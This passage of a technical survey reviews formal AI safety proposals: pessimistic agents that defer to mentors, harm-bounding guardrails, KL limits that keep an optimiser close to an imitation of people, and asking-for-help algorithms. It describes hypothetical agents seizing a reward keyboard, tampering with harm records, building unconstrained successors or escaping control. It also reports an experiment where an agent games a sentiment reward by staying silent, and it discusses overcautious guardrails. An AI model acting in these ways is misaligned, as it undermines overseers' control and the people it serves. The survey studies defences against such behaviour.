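$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

If the weight is $2^{-30}$ and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, $1-\beta$ must be below about $9 \times 10^{-12}$, so the plausible set has to cover all but about a hundred-billionth of the agent's belief.

Experience can help, and Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first $N$ actions, then using the agent's updated beliefs as its new prior. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$ and $\mu_E$ with $2^{-30}$. If the mentor's actions raise the true world's weight to one half, the weight of $\mu_E$ rises to $2^{-11}$, and a $1-\beta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ is enough.

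More experience with the mentor in charge would hardly improve on that, because $\mu_E$ stays $2^{10}$ times less probable than the truth for as long as $E$ hasn't happened. That factor depends on how complicated $E$ is. If each extra bit of description halves a model's prior weight, an event that takes 40 bits to describe requires $1-\beta$ to be below about $9 \times 10^{-15}$.

### Harmless novelty

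The proof works whether $E$ is good or bad, so it also applies if $E$ is the first use of a new drug that would have cured the patient. It covers many events at once, since it depends only on the true model keeping its weight. A $\beta$ high enough to block one 40-bit disaster therefore blocks every unprecedented event that takes 40 bits or fewer to describe.

Even the passage of time can count as novel. Reaching the millionth step is a simple event that has never happened before, and it will happen whichever action the agent takes. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would conclude that all its options might be worthless from then on, so it would ask the mentor to take that step.

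In his post, Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust, and that it might never become particularly superhuman. Rohin Shah writes in a comment on the post that Cohen also accepts that at a safe $\beta$ the agent may end up always deferring. This is consistent with the theorem that deferring dies out, because the theorem allows that to take longer than anyone could wait. Shah compares the proposal to impact measures and doubts that either can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful while ignoring what people value.

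Cohen hopes that a much lower $\beta$ would prevent some important failures. Suppose the agent's rewards could depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations expects seizing the keyboard to earn little if the first is right, so it works to satisfy the operators. Both explanations could have substantial weight, so $\beta$ wouldn't need to be extreme. Cohen and Hutter make this argument only informally.

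### Better than a coin-flipping mentor

Cohen and Hutter use a small example to show that the agent does more than copy its mentor. If it only copied, there would be little reason to give it rewards. In the example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to play heads or tails. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75.

However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up playing heads more than half the time. Its own policy is deterministic, and the value of that policy from every step onwards must eventually be at least about 0.75. Strict alternation falls short because, if each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, alternation that starts with tails is worth only about 0.74.

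An observer who suspects a bias towards heads will therefore eventually become 99% certain of it, which probably wouldn't happen if the mentor made every choice. This is consistent with the safety theorem, even though the observer's certainty is itself an unprecedented event, because the mentor can make the final toss. The agent plays enough heads to bring the observer close to 99% certainty, and the mentor then happens to throw one more.

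The same could happen with a real danger, because the theorem covers only the action that completes an event. The agent may help create a situation in which the mentor's next ordinary action is disastrous. Cohen points out that "an action that will eventually cause $E$" is also an event, but recognising it may take far more computation than recognising $E$, and the theorem might then not apply.

The mentor is also the easiest part of the system to exploit. Once the mentor causes an event and normal rewards follow, $\mu_E$ is refuted and the protection ends. For example, if someone tricks the mentor into disabling an alarm once, the agent loses its main reason not to disable it again.

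### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee without taking a minimum over models. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but it believes that rewards can go as low as $-L$, while real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. It defers whenever the best value it can expect is $-1$ or less. If it gives probability $p$ to a permanent reward of $-L$, that value is at most

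$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p$$

so it must defer once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough.

The agent also lets a mentor act for random stretches that become rarer over time, and it can have several mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it is nearly as good as the best mentor in all but some of its first $T$ steps, and that the number of exceptions grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. This improves on the 2020 agent, which had no such rate. But the constants in their bound grow with the square of $L$, so at $L = 999$ the bound is informative only after more than $10^{20}$ steps.

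On the safety side, the optimising part of the agent is never the first to cause an event $E$ if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. The condition doesn't depend on how complicated the world is, as the earlier bound did. A larger $L$ also covers repetitions. At a thousand times the minimum, the optimising part can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

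Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how often the agent defers for safety. The expected number of such steps is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior weight of $2^{-30}$, the bound is about two million. If $K(E) + C$ is 30, $L$ must be about a billion, and the bound rises to about two trillion. The actual number may be much lower, but these figures give some idea of how long "eventually" could be.

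The new agent has some of the old weaknesses. No computer can run it exactly, and it still can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors couldn't. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop. Stuart Armstrong's robot escaped an impact penalty in a similar way, by building a second robot.

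Any real version of the agent would have to replace the ideal predictor with a trained one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, works out when agents using the two predictors would defer at the same moments. If the trained predictor's probability for each outcome of each policy is off by at most $b$, its estimate of the best value is off by at most $(L+1)\,b$, plus any error in planning. When $L$ is a billion, $b$ has to be around a billionth for the estimate to be within 1 point. Designers can ensure that the agent never misses a necessary deferral by raising the threshold by $(L+1)\,b$, but it will then defer more often.

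Errors can also concentrate in rare situations, where deferring matters most. A predictor with an average error of 0.001 bits per training episode can have an error of one bit in a situation that arises once in a thousand episodes. Even if the trained agent defers at the right moments, it may act differently from the ideal agent the rest of the time. Suwandi gives an example where neither agent defers, but in one of the possible worlds the ideal agent's action earns 1 and the trained agent's earns 0.

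### Bounding the probability of harm

The same mathematics can check an agent's actions instead of choosing them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The paper compares the problem to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. A vote fails if the right expert is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the right expert's.

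Since some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail consults only a credible set. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. The bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{credible set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guarantee holds at every step and for every proposed action, as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. As in the 2020 proof, this is because the true theory's probability rarely falls far below its prior.

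Suppose models A to D from the earlier table put the chance of harm at 1%, 2%, 30% and 50%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the credible set contains A, B and C, so the bound is 30%. The weighted average over all four models is 6.6%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives a valid upper bound on harm. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts doesn't produce independent observations.

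Both versions assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An observer repeatedly tosses a fair coin but considers only two theories, that it is biased towards heads or that it is biased by the same amount towards tails. The evidence keeps shifting between these wrong theories, and each becomes overwhelmingly probable again and again, forever. Infra-Bayesianism tries to do without the assumption that the true theory has a positive prior.

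### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, and its average payout is the number of those features on a hidden list. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average payouts are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

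The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable hidden lists, so a 99% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-5}$. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail was too strict to be useful in this test. It rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average over all theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

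A guardrail that used the true theory also failed when its risk limit was too loose. With a limit of 10% per pull, an agent that always took the full risk would die in 93% of 25-pull episodes. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that behaves dangerously without also blocking some that don't. The proof applies to guardrails that must judge any possible program, and it doesn't estimate how many safe programs they would have to block.

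### Tampering with the record of harm

The worst-case rule has a clearer advantage when an agent could interfere with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can favour the right one. An averaging guardrail might give most of its weight to the theory about records, which doesn't count disabling the recorder as harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, the credible set very probably contains both theories. If the correct one counts tampering as harm, the worst-case guardrail can block the first attempt.

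If an attempt succeeded, the false records would count as evidence against the correct theory and might eventually push it out of the set. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the harm estimates. A forum post about the work, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, accepts that getting those estimates probably requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it actually knows. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

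### From the worst theory to an honest predictor

The latest work in this line relies less on the worst case. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system to estimate the probability that a statement is true, averaged over all the theories that fit its data. A guardrail then withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. This avoids the search for a worst plausible theory, which the 2024 paper left as an open problem. But if the correct theory has only a small share of the probability, the other theories can again outweigh it.

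Their main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. They group predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \cdot R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They haven't measured either number. One essential step, separating facts from things that people merely claimed, is so far only a list of requirements.

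The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's beliefs, not by the truth. It does not cover harm from mistakes due to missing data, which is the kind of harm Cohen and Hutter designed their agent to avoid.

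## Keeping an optimiser close to an imitation of trusted people

Developers can restrain an agent by using a predictor of harm to block its actions, or by using a predictor of human behaviour as its base distribution. Language model developers already do the second with the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps the trained model close to one that learned to imitate human-written text. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the idea to 2017 work by Natasha Jaques and others.

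In the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward model scores the finished answer and each token (a word or piece of a word) carries a charge of

$$\beta\,\big(\ln \pi(\text{token}) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})\big)$$

A token that the policy picks with probability 0.9 and the imitation with probability 0.3 incurs a penalty of $1.1\beta$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model was trained and the language is known to be reasonable. Language models give nearly every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so the penalty rules out almost no string completely.

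Some developers now weaken or drop the penalty for departing from the imitation, mostly when they train models to reason. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty preserved calibration and factual accuracy but held back progress in mathematics, because it is unbounded for tokens to which the imitation assigns low probability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the imitation with a recent snapshot of the trained model. Each replacement lets the model move further away, so the final model may end up far from the original imitation.

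### Behaviour that the imitator can't rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask whether the limit would still restrain a much more capable agent. They assume that the trusted people would never cause the outcome the designers fear. They also assume an ideal imitator, which considers every program that could predict people's actions, gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its prediction, $\xi$, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

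In a new situation, this imitator has to give some probability to things people would never do, because it has too little information to rule them out. The proof shows how an optimiser can use that probability. Let $E$ be any event that hasn't happened yet.

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a reward maximiser.
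2. The twin needs some extra bits, $\Delta$, to describe $E$, the reward and how good a policy to search for. Its prior weight is therefore smaller by a factor of at most $2^\Delta$.
3. Until $E$ happens, the program and its twin predict the same things, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a twin. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
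5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximiser gives it, and the maximiser's KL divergence from the imitator is at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relied on a similar twin, a world-model that agreed with the truth until $E$ and then predicted zero reward. That twin made the agent cautious, but an optimiser can exploit the one described here.

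As a theorem, the result covers any reward $U$, any unprecedented event $E$ and any target value $v$ below the best achievable. When $E$ happens, there is a policy $\pi$ that is worth more than $v$ and satisfies

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \big(K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,p) + d\big)\ln 2$$

Here $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $p$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. (The paper's own statement divides by $\ln 2$ where the proof multiplies, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

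If the four terms add up to 30 bits, the whole departure uses at most 21 nats of the agent's budget, including everything the agent does afterwards. The agent can imitate people until $E$ happens, using none of its budget, and then use all of it. A quantilizer's cap on the probability ratio has the same weakness when its base is an imitation, because the switch makes no sequence more than $2^\Delta$ times as likely as it is under the imitation.

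How much this matters depends on what an agent must do to get near-maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure such reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so $K(U)$ would be small.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human behaviour in the training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed.

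This is because reaching a particular step is an event, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions. After a million steps, "step ten million" has never happened, and it is only slightly harder to describe than "step one million". An agent that runs only briefly may never reach the simplest of these events, but other new ones will come up. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

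Even if the people and the agent both have a small KL divergence from the imitator, the agent's divergence from the people can be infinite. Suppose people never press a certain button, while the imitator presses it 1% of the time and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite. Training an imitator on people's actions makes only the people's divergence from the imitator small.

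Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Even if the imitation were perfect, a limit of 0.05 on this distance would let an agent do something 5% of the time that people never do.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher by adjusting the probabilities that the same model gave to the teacher's next token. A separate program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

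A fixed KL penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore imposed a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total KL divergence over the conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silent turns, after which the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent still used nearly all of them to steer the conversation toward silence.

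GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two policies:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, the average divergence per token fell, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is small, and they advise developers to watch the total divergence.

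A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is plausible, but they didn't count any conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the base model.

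The experiment leaves much of the theory untested. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event. Silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward, so the experiment provides no evidence that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. The researchers also did only seven training runs, and they discarded one of the four with 10 nats because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others. The results do show that an optimiser can turn a language model towards a simple behaviour that its users wouldn't want, even under a fairly tight limit.

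### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The proposed remedy is to replace the average with a minimum. The plausible set now contains models of the trusted people, chosen by the same rule as the credible set of theories about harm, so a smaller $\alpha$ lets in more models. The pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. With three plausible models of a teacher, that might look like this:

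| Teacher's next move | Model A (weight 60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers the student | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| sets an exercise | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |

An agent that stays silent on this turn would incur a penalty of $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, relative to the average, and an infinite penalty relative to the lowest probabilities. The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, and the imitator asks a person to choose with the remaining probability of 0.2.

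The proof that this limit is strict enough is short. Suppose the true model of the people, $\mu$, is in the plausible set. The minimum can't exceed any member's probability, so $\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every sequence of actions $a$, and

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\nu_\alpha(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Any policy within a budget of $b$ nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within $b$ nats of the real people. If those people would never do something, no policy within a finite budget does it either. Cohen and colleagues describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

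As with the credible set, the true model very probably stays in the plausible set forever if $\alpha$ is far below the model's prior weight, $w(\mu)$.

The agent must be able to ask for help, or it would soon run out of budget. In the example, even an agent that rescales the lowest probabilities to sum to one and follows them exactly uses $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats, per step. A budget of 20 nats would last about 90 such steps. If every action has zero probability under at least one plausible model, the agent can only ask for help.

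Staying close to an imitation of people also limits what the optimiser can achieve. On the LessWrong page *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this, and hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible.

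### How often the imitator asks

The pessimistic imitator comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that the learner could start afresh after each attempt, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Their imitator has one life, and they prove that its chance of asking at each step, $\theta_t$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\mu)} + 12\Big)$$

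where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so the chance of asking goes to zero, but the number of questions need not be finite. If the chance at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop entirely.

They also simulated an assistant to a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of her and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked 487 questions on average, or roughly one for every 25 recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. If all the models start equally probable, the theorem's bound for this case is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, so the proof gives almost no information about how often a real system would ask.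 The authors don't know whether the bound's dependence on $\alpha$ can be improved.

The bound also applies only to an imitator acting alone. An optimiser kept close to the imitator may encounter different situations, and the 2024 paper does not derive how often it would ask for help. Both papers assume realizability, though Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that no computational model will match a real person exactly.

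### Hypotheses that behave well until it matters

Some models in the plausible set might predict people accurately for a long time and then deliberately predict something harmful. Such a model could be a program with its own aims that predicts well only so that the imitator keeps using it. Researchers call this an inner alignment problem. Cohen's post about the 2021 paper is titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021).

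Under the minimum rule, a bad model can't by itself make the imitator take a harmful action. The imitator takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and the true model is one of them. If a bad model gives zero probability to something people would do, the imitator asks more often. A bad model can also shift ordinary choices slightly. If people choose two options equally often and a bad model gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%, the imitator asks 10% of the time, and the second option is chosen 55% of the time overall.

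In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried about large numbers of bad models. Suppose there are $N$ equally probable models, one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. If a different bad model disagrees with the rest on each decision, the imitator has to ask about every decision and learns little from each answer. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w(\mu)$. Christiano thought $w(\mu)$ might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

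Cohen replied that this case is unrealistic for most of training, since an ordinary observation would rule out a large share of the wrong models at once. Later, the important quantity is the weight of the bad models relative to the true one. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the true model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective bad one, which could mean $2^{100}$ questions. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a bad model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

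Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that asks less often, for yes-or-no decisions and people who behave predictably. Suppose the bad models have a combined prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and the true model a prior weight of at least $\delta$. The predictor asks only when the remaining models disagree and neither answer leads by more than $\varepsilon$. At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one model, and at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ are left. The total is of the order of

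$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is one in a million, that is about a thousand questions instead of a million. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for predictable people, but still thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more.

The two sides disagree about how simple bad models are compared with true ones, and neither had a way to measure this. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that advanced imitators of people could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016.

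Evan Hubinger raised a more practical objection in the same thread. Developers train neural networks by searching for one good model, and networks trained in the same way tend to make similar errors. Kosoy suggested training networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models that shared their pretraining also made similar errors, so varying the starting point of only the final training stage would probably not be enough.

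### Approximations that can run

Cohen and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate the pessimistic imitator. They think an ensemble of models may be a step towards an approximation, but are reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

The closest practical method to the pessimistic imitator is consensus sampling, a 2025 method that accepts an answer only if enough models assign it a high probability. With one model assumed safe and a single round allowed, it returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns it, and abstains with the remaining probability. In this case, it applies the pessimistic imitator's rule to whole answers, with a handful of trained models as the plausible set.

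Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. When set to assume that two sources were safe, the method never returned an image with a hidden number for any of 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may agree much less, and small disagreements add up over a long answer. If the lowest probabilities for each possible next token add up to 99%, an imitator that samples from them and asks for help the remaining 1% of the time will ask at least once in more than 99% of 500-token answers.

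*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to avoid the abstentions. When every round fails, its algorithm returns one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. If $Z$ is the chance of acceptance in each of $R$ rounds, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most

$$R \cdot (\text{average risk of the safe models}) + (1-Z)^R \cdot (\text{risk of the substitute answer})$$

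The paper treats the second term as negligible, which is reasonable when the models overlap a lot. But when $Z$ is 1% and the algorithm runs for ten rounds, it returns a substitute 90% of the time, and the bound doesn't limit how risky the substitute is. Running a thousand rounds would nearly eliminate substitutes but multiply the first term by a hundred.

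## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The worst-case Bayesian agent and the pessimistic imitator both ask a person for help, but their guarantees need a prior that includes the true world or an exact model of the person. Newer theory drops the prior and instead assumes that what a mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent asks for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about.

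### Why a low average error is not enough

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the total by which its score falls short of a reference policy's. A typical guarantee is that regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If each mistake adds one point of regret, that means about 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. The mistake rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and approaches zero, but the number of mistakes keeps growing. That is good enough for an agent that recommends films, but if every mistake is a fatal crash, it means about 100 fatal crashes in the first 10,000 rounds.

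Small risks also add up, as they did with the exploding slot machine. If each action is 99.9% safe, an agent's probability of taking 1,000 actions without a disaster is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this multiplication into the objective. In each round the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who then picks one. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the difference between two such products:

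$$\text{regret} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{agent's action})$$

If the mentor would avoid irreversible mistakes in all $T$ rounds with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

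The agent never observes the payoffs, because people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To carry an answer over to a new situation, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|$$

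So using the mentor's answer from a similar situation $x'$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two.

### Ask constantly or almost certainly fail

Local generalisation alone is not enough for the agent to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. The agent can then be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

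Suppose each situation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and $L = 1$. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each decides which action has no risk there. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle, the most that local generalisation allows. An answer in one section doesn't help predict which action is safe in any other.

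If the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds, it asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

An agent that asked 10,000 times could cover most of these sections, but the worst case for that agent would have more sections. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would do so little harm that an agent that was always wrong would still have about a 78% chance of survival.

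### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The bad case arises only if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which policies in the class can give every combination of yes-or-no answers. The class of policies "brake above some speed", with one policy for each threshold, has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes a driver brake at 50 but not at 60.

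A finite VC dimension is enough if situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an adversary picks each exact situation, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the most mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The braking rule doesn't meet this condition, because the adversary can keep choosing speeds in the middle of the range that is still uncertain.

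In each round the algorithm works like this:

1. It draws a policy at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and looks up the action that policy proposes.
2. It finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is further away than a set threshold, it asks.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. In a random share of rounds it asks regardless, and uses the answer to update its weights on the policies.

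Learning reduces the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. With a million rounds, one feature between 0 and 1, and $L = 1$, the algorithm asks at random in 10% of rounds and uses a threshold of 1/10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1/10,000, for a total of about 1%. When situations have $n$ features, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$.

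The longer the agent is going to run, the stricter the threshold needs to be, because risk accumulates over the run.

This is a worst-case guarantee. The plausible set contains every risk function that satisfies local generalisation, and the bound holds for all of them because the agent never sees the risks and so behaves the same under each. The guarantee protects the agent only relative to the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding an application if no mentor is nearly always safe. It also relies on the measure of distance, so anyone who can make a dangerous situation look familiar can stop the agent from asking for help.

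### When actions have lasting effects

In that model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its regret is measured on the situations it meets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where some moves cannot be reversed.

Plaut and colleagues give "Heaven or Hell" as an example of a trap. One action leads forever to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which without a mentor. Some theories count an agent in Hell as a success because every action there is equally good. According to Plaut and colleagues, the reward guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is of this kind. They instead compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same starting point, so an agent in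 Hell has nearly the largest regret possible.

Their proof converts one kind of guarantee into another in three steps:

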